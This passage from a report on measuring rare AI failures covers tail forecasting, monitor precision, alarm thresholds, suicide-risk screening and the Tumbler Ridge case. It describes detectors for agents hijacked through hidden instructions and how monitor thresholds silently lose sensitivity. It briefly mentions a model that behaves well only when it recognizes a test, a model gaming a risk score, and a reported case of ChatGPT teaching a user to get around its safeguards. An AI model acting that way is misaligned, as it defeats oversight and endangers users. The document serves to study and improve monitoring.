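score = −ln(−ln *p*)

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, implies that these points should lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions:

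ln(share of inputs scoring above *s*) = *as* + *b*

To find the score that only one input in *n* will exceed, they set the share to 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose that the developer tests 1,000 inputs. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth most dangerous 1 in 1,000,000. About one input in 100 is as dangerous as the tenth. The scores are −2.22 and −2.63, so a tenfold increase in the number of inputs raises the highest score by about 0.41. Extending that line gives:

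| Number of inputs | Highest elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Each of the 1,000 inputs would be unlikely to cause a failure when the developer tried it, but a much larger sample is forecast to include an input that causes one fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. For four Claude models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence containing the information.

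The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still about 50-fold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been very far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny because the target was a single exact sentence, and a large relative error in a tiny probability may not matter much.

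The researchers compared this method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its estimates were off by a factor of about 250 on average and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores. Most inputs are far from causing a failure, so a curve fitted to all of them can be badly wrong about the few that are close.

In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each request at least 100 times and checked the answers for a key term. The forecasts were off by only about 1.5-fold on average, and they correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

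Many failures can occur even when the highest elicitation probability is low. If each of the invented assistant's 5,000 daily crisis conversations has an elicitation probability of 2%, there are about 100 failures a day. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each input once. Those forecasts were off by about 20-fold on average, compared with more than 300-fold for the log-normal baseline.

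### Why the line is usually too high and sometimes much too low

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the errors in this forecast of the highest score come from. One source is chance in the sample, which usually makes the forecast too high. With 1,000 inputs, the method assumes that about 1 in 1,000 inputs will exceed the top score. That is right on average, but sometimes the top input is far more unusual, and on the plot's logarithmic scale those cases pull the average to about 1 in 1,800. The method therefore treats the top score as less unusual than it typically is. The tenth-highest score is hardly affected, so the line rises too fast.

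An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), calls this the "safety-favorable direction". Schwarzer and Niekum now warn developers against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the model and on how many scores the developer uses. The forecast can also err in either direction if the true relationship is curved.

The third source always pushes the forecast down. The test inputs may lack a rare kind of input that is much more dangerous than the rest. Suppose 1 in 2,500 of the invented assistant's crisis conversations is in a private code, and the model answers half of these dangerously. About two coded conversations occur each day, but a test set of 1,000 crisis conversations has only a 33% chance of including any. If it includes none, the ten highest scores all come from conversations in ordinary language, and the line through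 them contains no information about the code. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no method could then forecast accurately from the common inputs alone.

The forecast was also too low on real messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In an example they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only a third of cases. But a single language model had written their requests for each substance from the same instructions, so those requests probably varied less than real messages do.

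Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In their two main experiments, where the test inputs usually included none of a rare, dangerous kind, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and made the worst failures less likely. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so developers should check it with measurements they did not use in training.

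### Models available only through an interface

Outside researchers can usually send a commercial model a prompt and read the answer, but can't see the probabilities the model assigned to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method that needs only the answers, and tests it by estimating how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer.

The researchers start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produced the longest answers. They make small changes to these to get 900 new prompts, going back to the previous prompt whenever a change makes the answer too short. They then keep the top 10% and repeat. Each round reaches answers about ten times as rare as the last.

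For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its "high" setting, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. By then, about a third of the prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which was the target. The estimate was therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 calls to the model. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 1 in 76, from 1,900 calls.

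Length is a convenient measure because an answer of 8,000 tokens is clearly closer to the target than one of 800. To use the method for dangerous answers in a crisis, a developer would need a score, rather than a pass or fail, that showed which safe answers were closest to being dangerous.

The starting prompts also did not resemble real messages. The researchers generated them by picking random points in a mathematical space and finding the nearest tokens from a small language model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The paper says its probabilities should be read "not as estimates of deployment prevalence" but as a common standard for comparing models.

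### Whether the test inputs resemble real ones

Importance sampling can accurately estimate the probability that a single message elicits a harmful answer, but the estimate may not hold if the wording changes even slightly. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The probability of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request, it rose from 0.02% to 45% in the most dangerous wording.

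Averaging over many inputs helps only if they represent real traffic. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast was accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so almost every request in the second group had a near copy in the first. Real traffic also contains requests that nobody has tested in any wording.

Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs and later inputs come from the same source, and did not study what happens when they don't. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this with a game in which users try to make a model reveal a password. When the test inputs contained only the mildest kind of attack and the later inputs the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sources of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any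 amount in their worst cases, if the volume is large enough.

Some difference is unavoidable for a live product. In OpenAI's replay study, failure rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. People also adapt to the model, for example by rephrasing a question it refused to answer.

Wu and Hilton suggest using a much broader range of inputs than the model is likely to receive, so that anything a user might write has at least a small chance of appearing. They have in mind a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. A method that could handle such a broad range might show that a catastrophic failure is possible, but the resulting probability would not predict how often the failure will happen.

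### When the situation itself is rare

The invented assistant's model fails in 2% of crisis conversations, so a developer can estimate that rate from 1,000 of them without any of these methods. The methods become useful when failures are rarer. Suppose an improved version fails in only 1 in 10,000 crisis conversations, or about once every two days. To expect ten failures, the developer would need 200 million conversations from ordinary traffic or 100,000 crisis conversations. If importance sampling gave the same 10- to 20-fold saving as in Angell and colleagues' tests, 5,000 to 10,000 answers to crisis conversations could be enough.

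That saving depends on the failures being spread across many conversations. If the new version always failed in 1 of every 10,000 crisis conversations and never in the rest, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one of the dangerous conversations.

Extrapolating from ordinary traffic would be worse, because most random samples of 1,000 conversations contain no crisis, so the ten highest scores would mostly come from other subjects. The developer should instead start with a representative sample of crisis conversations, not a set of deliberately hard ones. Going from 1,000 crisis conversations to a year's 1.8 million would mean extrapolating slightly beyond the thousandfold range that Jones and colleagues tested. Estimating elicitation probabilities from repeated answers would also take a great many answers per conversation, because even 100 can't distinguish a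 probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million.

The developer still has to estimate the prevalence of crises from ordinary traffic. This is much easier than counting failures, because about 192,000 random conversations would contain the 96 crises needed to estimate prevalence to within 20%. The developer also has to repeat the estimate as traffic changes. If crises became twice as common one winter, the number of dangerous answers would double even if every elicitation probability stayed the same.

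## Setting the alarm threshold on live traffic

A developer measuring a failure rate can wait for the results, but a user in acute crisis needs help during the conversation. A monitor on live traffic gives each conversation a risk score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its system because it could not otherwise detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

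### Calculating precision

Precision follows from prevalence, sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Among all conversations, the share that are crises and set off the monitor is prevalence × sensitivity. The share that are harmless and set it off anyway is (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate]

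It is often easier to work with the ratio of true to false alarms:

true alarms ÷ false alarms = [prevalence/(1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity/false-positive rate]

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. It is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a crisis than a harmless conversation. The invented assistant's monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, so its likelihood ratio is 90. With one crisis for every 1,999 other conversations, the monitor raises about 22 false alarms (1,999/90) for each true one.

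Suppose the developer can also run the same monitor at a stricter setting, which catches 70% of crises and wrongly flags 0.1% of other conversations (again, invented figures). One day of traffic then looks like this:

| Setting | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Crises missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose (90% and 1%) | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% | 500 |
| Strict (70% and 0.1%) | 3,500 | 9,995 | 26% | 1,500 |

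The strict setting is six times as precise as the loose one, but it misses three times as many crises. Moving from strict to loose catches 1,000 more crises and adds 89,955 false alarms, so only 1.1% of the extra alarms are real. A developer choosing between the two settings should use this 1.1% rather than the loose setting's overall precision of 4.3%, which includes the easy cases that the strict setting already catches.

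Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. Even if the loose setting caught every crisis, its precision would rise only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.045% for half of its alarms to be real at 90% sensitivity.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two break-ins a day leave traces in ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 comes from a break-in. Even a detector that flagged all of these records would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would be real.

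If the detector examines groups of ten records and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 groups, it raises 100 false alarms a day and two real ones. A security officer might have time to check them all, but Axelsson expected the officer would soon learn to ignore them. Research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Nobody had yet run such experiments with security staff, and a team whose whole job is to read flagged conversations may be more patient than an officer with other duties. But if half is the limit, even the assistant's strict setting would raise too many false alarms.

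### Why a good ranking is not enough

Developers often summarize a monitor's quality with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on prevalence, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when true cases are rare.

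An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads while working for someone else. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited 11 evaluations of systems meant to detect such attacks or other abnormal behavior. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Successful attacks are probably much rarer in real use.

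They then tested their own detectors. A simple statistical model based on which tools an agent had used, and how, had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, it caught 77% of attacks in new sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. A small neural network with an AUROC of 0.936 caught only 68% of attacks, but its precision at the same attack rate would be 0.238, three times as high.

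The choice of harmless sessions mattered as much as the rarity of attacks. The statistical model wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The precision of 0.076 comes from a test set in which hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions.

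The same thing can happen in live traffic without any change in the monitor. A popular television drama about suicide might increase the share of hard negatives in the invented assistant's traffic from 1% to 2%. If the loose setting flagged 20% of them, the monitor would raise about 19,000 more false alarms a day, even if no more users were in crisis.

A threshold chosen on one set of data may also fail on another. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in one collection and 31.3% in another. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.32 on the first collection and 0.054 on the second. The 0.32 figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.59) because the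 first collection had only 392 harmless sessions. The second collection is synthetic, so neither is a good guide to any particular company's traffic. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a threshold on their own traffic before trusting the alarms.

### Adding a second check

A developer can improve precision by having a slower, more expensive model check every conversation that the monitor flags. Ash, the mental health chatbot, uses a design of this kind. Suppose that the invented assistant's second check confirms 90% of real crises and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless conversations. Used after the loose setting, it gives:

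| | Crises | Harmless conversations | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the monitor | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 4,050 | 1,999 | 67% |

Overall sensitivity falls to 90% × 90% = 81%, but this setup still catches 550 more crises than the strict setting, with a fifth as many false alarms. The expensive model has to process only about 1% of the traffic.

These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors, but the second check is probably less accurate on flagged conversations than on others. The 99,950 false alarms are conversations that one model has already mistaken for a crisis, such as song lyrics, scenes from novels and nurses' questions about patients. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of them instead of 2%, 19,990 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 17%.

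Shared errors are less of a problem for sensitivity. The monitor probably catches the more obvious crises, so the second check may recognize more than 90% of them. Overall sensitivity would then be above 81%, although it could not exceed the monitor's own 90%.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude and with a Llama model from Meta, and compared the sessions that each version flagged. The two versions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 means two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Two fairly accurate monitors will agree often even if their errors are unrelated, but a rough calculation from these monitors' error rates suggests that independent errors would have given a kappa of at most about 0.5. Both versions used the same written instructions, which may explain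 some of the overlap.

The developer should therefore test the second check on conversations that the monitor has flagged, because a 2% error rate on ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how well it will handle flagged ones.

A developer who cares most about sensitivity could instead run both models on all traffic and act if either one raises an alarm. If the models' errors are independent, this would catch 99% of crises but also raise about 298,000 false alarms a day, with a precision of 1.6%. The expensive model would also have to read all 10 million conversations.

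A second check also takes time. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) discusses fraudsters who impersonate someone on a video call. Even an accurate detector cannot prevent the loss if it identifies the fake only after the victim has sent the money. The paper proposes measuring how quickly a system intervenes as well as how often it is right. A language model may need only seconds to check a crisis conversation, but a human reviewer may not reach it until the user has gone. An app can show a helpline message immediately and leave slower measures to the reviewers.

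### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and on what happens in each case. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in crisis, *B* the harm that acting would prevent if so, and *C* the harm that acting would do if not. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. The threshold *pₜ* is the probability at which the two are equal:

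*pₜ*/(1 − *pₜ*) = *C*/*B*

Medical researchers use this rule to decide when a test result justifies treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 5% would imply that he considers it 19 times as bad.

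The same rule can compare whole monitors. Researchers calculate a monitor's net benefit by subtracting its false alarms from its true ones, after multiplying the false alarms by *C*/*B*. They usually divide the result by the number of cases, but the daily total is easier to read here. This table shows the invented assistant's net benefit in crises a day, assuming independent errors for the second check:

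| A miss is as bad as | Loose | Strict | Loose with second check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 false alarms | −5,495 | 2,500 | 3,850 |
| 100 false alarms | 3,500 | 3,400 | 4,030 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 4,400 | 3,490 | 4,048 |

If a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose setting alone does more harm than having no monitor. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the loose setting alone is the best choice, because the second check discards 450 real crises. The loose setting alone becomes the best choice at a ratio of about 218.

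The rule works only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities, a property called calibration. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) complain in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* that researchers who build models to predict suicide almost entirely overlook calibration. The same mistake is easy to make with an enriched test set. Suppose the developer trains the monitor on equal numbers of crisis and harmless conversations, and it gives a new conversation a 99% chance of being a crisis. Live traffic has 1,999 harmless conversations for each crisis, so the odds of 99 to 1 become 99 to 1,999, and the real probability is about 4.7%.

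### Setting the threshold by review capacity

Many organizations set the threshold by starting from the number of cases their staff can handle. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* reports the accuracy of suicide-risk predictions for the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of risk scores. It explains that health systems choose among such cutoffs based partly on staff capacity and on how well the available treatment works.

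Flagging a percentage that suits a clinic can produce far too many alerts for a chatbot. Flagging the top 1% of the invented assistant's conversations would produce 100,000 alerts a day. Only 5,000 conversations a day involve a crisis, so even a perfect monitor that flagged 100,000 would have a precision of 5%.

A fixed review capacity also means missing more people in crisis when crises become more common. Suppose the assistant's reviewers can read 6,500 conversations a day, enough for the 6,049 that pass both stages. If crises became twice as common, about 10,100 conversations would pass, and the developer would have to raise the threshold until no more than 6,500 did.

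Keeping the number of alarms constant can also hide a monitor that has stopped working. Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, where the old thresholds produced far too many false alarms. They then reset the thresholds so that the detectors flagged the usual share of sessions. This made the workload manageable again, but the neural network's sensitivity fell to between 12% and 27%, which a manager who watched only the length of the queue would not have noticed.

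The cost rule can help a developer decide how many reviewers to hire. A reviewer who reads 50 a day of the extra alarms that the loose setting raises over the strict one will find a real crisis about every other day. If finding one crisis is worth a day or two of a reviewer's time, the developer has too few reviewers and should hire more before raising the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold for each action

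A false alarm that triggers a helpline message costs the user a moment of attention. One that sends police to the user's home could be frightening or dangerous. The developer therefore needs a different threshold for each action, even if all of them use the same risk score. These ratios are invented:

| Action | False alarms worth accepting to catch one more crisis | Lowest probability worth acting on |
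|---|---:|---:|
| Show a helpline message | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ask a person to read the conversation | 100 | 1% |
| Block the answer or ban the account | 10 | 9% |
| Call the police | 1 | 50% |

With these values, the loose setting is good enough for helpline messages and barely good enough for human review, since 1.1% of its extra alarms are real. The strict setting's average precision of 26% might justify blocking an answer. Of the designs considered here, only the one with a second check has an average precision above the 50% needed for a police call, and only if the two stages make fairly independent errors.

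The ratios also depend on how much good the action does. Banning a suicidal user may prevent very little harm, because it removes the chatbot without providing any help. The ban would then be a poor choice even if the monitor were always right.

Precision also doesn't show the total number of mistakes, which can be very large. With the second check, the assistant still raises 1,999 false alarms a day, or about 730,000 a year. A developer who called the police for every alarm would send officers to that many people a year who were not in crisis.

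A much higher false-positive rate is acceptable for helpline messages, but there is still a limit. In the running example, the average user has five conversations a week. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that user would see an unnecessary helpline message two or three times a year. At 10%, they would see one every other week and might learn to ignore the messages, as Axelsson's security officer learned to ignore alarms.

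### Evidence from suicide-risk screening

Psychiatrists have argued for years about how much precision a suicide-risk model needs. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Sensitivity was 45% to 82% and the false-positive rate was 5% to 9%. Precision was only 6% to 17%, even though many of the studies covered psychiatric patients and other high-risk groups.

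Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would perform in different populations:

| Population and outcome | Prevalence over a year | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

They concluded that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommended that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer them all effective aftercare. An earlier review, *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, estimated that 34 out of 35 people predicted to die by suicide will not.

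Other researchers reply that low precision can be acceptable if the response is cheap and safe. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, estimated how accurate a model must be to justify its cost in US primary care. They compared a program of safety planning and follow-up calls with a course of cognitive behavioral therapy:

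| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Reduction in risk of a suicide attempt | 17% | 53% |
| Precision needed for predicting attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for predicting deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

The calls would be worth their cost even if only about 1 in 1,400 of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. Ross and colleagues counted a program as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of healthy life, so a health system with less money would need higher precision. Their model treats a false alarm mainly as a waste of money and time, so it is a poor guide to actions that could hurt the person wrongly flagged.

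Seyedsalehi and Fazel use these results to argue that nobody should reject a model for low precision without considering what the model is for. Fazel helped develop one such model, but the argument is sound. However, it lacks direct evidence. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study testing whether using any suicide-prediction model in practice improves patients' outcomes.

Both sides could accept a simple offer of help on weak evidence while opposing forced treatment on the same evidence. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* makes this distinction, ruling out the use of such models for coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds because precision is low and the potential harm is high. It also warns that police "wellness" checks may harm some groups more than others.

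A chatbot's crisis monitor has an easier task than the models Spittal and colleagues reviewed. It looks for signs of a crisis that the user is already describing, while those models predict what a patient will do over the following months. A likelihood ratio of 90 is therefore plausible for the monitor, even though the combined estimates for the models were only 6.5 to 9.9. But a correct alarm means only that the user is in crisis, and most people in crisis will not die by suicide, so the share of alarms that precede a death would be far lower than the monitor's precision.

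The medical studies also suggest a way to raise precision without a better monitor, because risk varies greatly between groups and over time. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* found that US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals had a suicide rate roughly five times as high in the first week as in the second half of the first year. Suppose a clinician had confirmed a crisis for some of the assistant's users in the past week, and 1 in 20 of their new conversations involved another crisis. The loose setting's precision would be 83% for these users. The developer could then act on weaker signals from them than from other users, but it would have to keep sensitive records about their mental health.

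Spittal and colleagues' advice to help everyone also applies to chatbots. If the model's ordinary answers are safe for a person in crisis, that person depends less on the monitor noticing them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Different actions can have different thresholds, as a case from British Columbia shows. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

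OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, which led to the ban. They decided not to refer the case to the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

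By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. It now recognizes that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would report it to the police. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and to reassess its automated thresholds periodically.

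In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The same month, Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) described an American journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the model's answers were also dangerous, and no threshold for calling the police would have corrected them.

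The automated alarm worked on the shooter's first account. OpenAI flagged the conversation and a person read it, so a lower flagging threshold would have made no difference. The important decision was whether to call the police, and OpenAI required much stronger evidence for that than for a ban. OpenAI banned the account, but this did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT.

### What one outcome can show about a threshold

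The shooting proves that the old criteria for calling the police could miss a real attacker, and it shows how terrible a miss can be. But a threshold applies to every account that looks similar, so whether it was too high also depends on how many of the others belonged to people who would never hurt anyone, which we can't tell from this case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts a year for similar conversations and that one of the users later carries out an attack. The best estimate of the risk per banned user is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, a more than 200-fold range. The estimate is also biased upward, because these accounts are being examined as a result of the shooting, so the year was chosen because it contained an attack.

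Suppose preventing an attack is worth 10,000 needless police visits. If the police could prevent every attack they were warned about, OpenAI should report any account with a risk above 0.01%. If they could prevent only one in ten, the threshold would be 0.1%. Both thresholds lie well inside the confidence interval, so OpenAI still could not tell whether reporting all 1,000 accounts would do more good than harm.

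Anyone who knows about an attack can write a rule that would have caught the attacker. OpenAI's new criteria would catch this account, but that is only weak evidence that they are better, because a rule that reported everyone would catch it too. OpenAI could learn more by applying the old and new criteria to a random sample of accounts it has already banned, without telling the reviewers what happened later. The difference would show how many more people the new criteria would report to the police, a figure that O'Leary's letter doesn't give.

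## Finding what the monitor misses and noticing change

So far we have assumed that the invented assistant's monitor has a sensitivity of 90%. A real developer has to measure sensitivity, and can't do so from flagged conversations alone. If experts read only the conversations flagged in a day, they will confirm 4,500 crises but see none that the monitor missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. The same would happen with a monitor that caught only half of all crises.

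Epidemiologists call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only when a man's blood test is above some threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans has a biopsy, so their five cancers stand for about 50. Three in four patients with abnormal scans have one, so their 50 cancers stand for about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

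### Auditing conversations that raised no alarm

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes devised this correction for medical tests. To use it, the assistant's developer has experts read a random sample of flagged conversations and another of unflagged ones, then scales up each result (the sample sizes are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations in a day | 104,450 | 9,895,550 |
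| Experts' random sample | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Crises in the sample | 86 | 5 |
| Estimated crises in a day | 4,491 | 495 |

The estimated sensitivity is 4,491/(4,491 + 495), or 90%. Without scaling up, it would have been 86/91, or 95%.

The method assumes that, among conversations with the same monitor result, the experts' choice of which to read doesn't depend on whether the user is in crisis. Random selection guarantees this. Unflagged conversations that users complained about probably contain more crises than other unflagged conversations, so reading only those would make the estimated sensitivity too low. If the choice also depends on a second monitor's alarms, the developer has to scale up each combination of the two monitors' results separately. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes such an extension for three screening tests.

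The estimate depends heavily on a few misses. Five misses in the sample are compatible with about 160 to 1,150 a day, so the assistant's sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 97%. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%, and finding one would raise it to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The corrected results were about as imprecise as those from 100 people who all had the test, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no misses. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single miss would have lowered this to 70%.

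Both samples must also be checked to the same standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a screening test look too accurate. A developer would make this mistake by having clinicians review the flagged conversations and a language model review the unflagged ones. If the model recognized only three of the five crises the monitor missed, the estimated sensitivity would rise from 90% to 94%. If the model also wrongly labeled 0.1% of harmless conversations as crises, it would add about 100 false misses, and the estimate would fall to about 31%. Experts can remove the false misses by reading the conversations the model labels as crises, but this won't recover the two crises it overlooked.

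Lawyers use a similar check when they have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read. After software picks out the documents that look relevant, they draw a random sample from the discarded ones and count how many are relevant. The relevant share of the sample is called elusion. In the assistant's audit, it is 5 in 100,000, or 0.005%. The test assumes that the sample is drawn from all the discarded documents and that reviewers can recognize a relevant one.

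However, low elusion does not imply high sensitivity. A monitor that never flagged anything would still have an elusion of only 0.05%, the prevalence of crisis. The developer has to compare the number of misses with the number of crises caught. If a sample of 60,000 unflagged conversations contained no crises, the rule of three would limit the misses to about 495 a day. If the monitor catches 4,500 crises a day, its sensitivity is at least 90%.

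Auditing for dangerous answers is much harder. In the earlier example, where the screen missed 40 of the day's 100 failures, only about 1 in 250,000 unflagged conversations contains a failure, and two out of three audits of 100,000 such conversations would find none. The developer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily just below the alarm threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

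### Other ways to find misses

Users see every answer they receive, including those in conversations the monitor ignored, so their reports can reveal a kind of failure nobody had anticipated. But user reports are a poor way to count failures. Dobi and colleagues note that people under-report many harms and that some people don't report content they were looking for. Across Pinterest's policy areas, measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. A person in crisis may also not complain about an answer that agrees with their despair. Reporting habits also change. If news coverage raised the share of dangerous answers that users report from 2% to 4%, the assistant's developer would receive four reports a day instead of two from the same model.

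Hospital records, lawsuits and police investigations start from a harm, so they can expose failures that both the monitor and the user missed. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. But these records cover only failures that led to serious harm, and only when somebody connected the harm with a chatbot. They often arrive months late and don't show how many similar conversations ended safely.

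A second monitor can help estimate how many crises the first one misses. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries marks. For two monitors, the estimate is

total crises = (crises caught by A × crises caught by B) ÷ crises caught by both

If monitor A catches 4,500 crises, monitor B catches 3,500 and both catch 3,150, the estimated total is 5,000. Together they caught 4,850, leaving an estimated 150 that neither caught.

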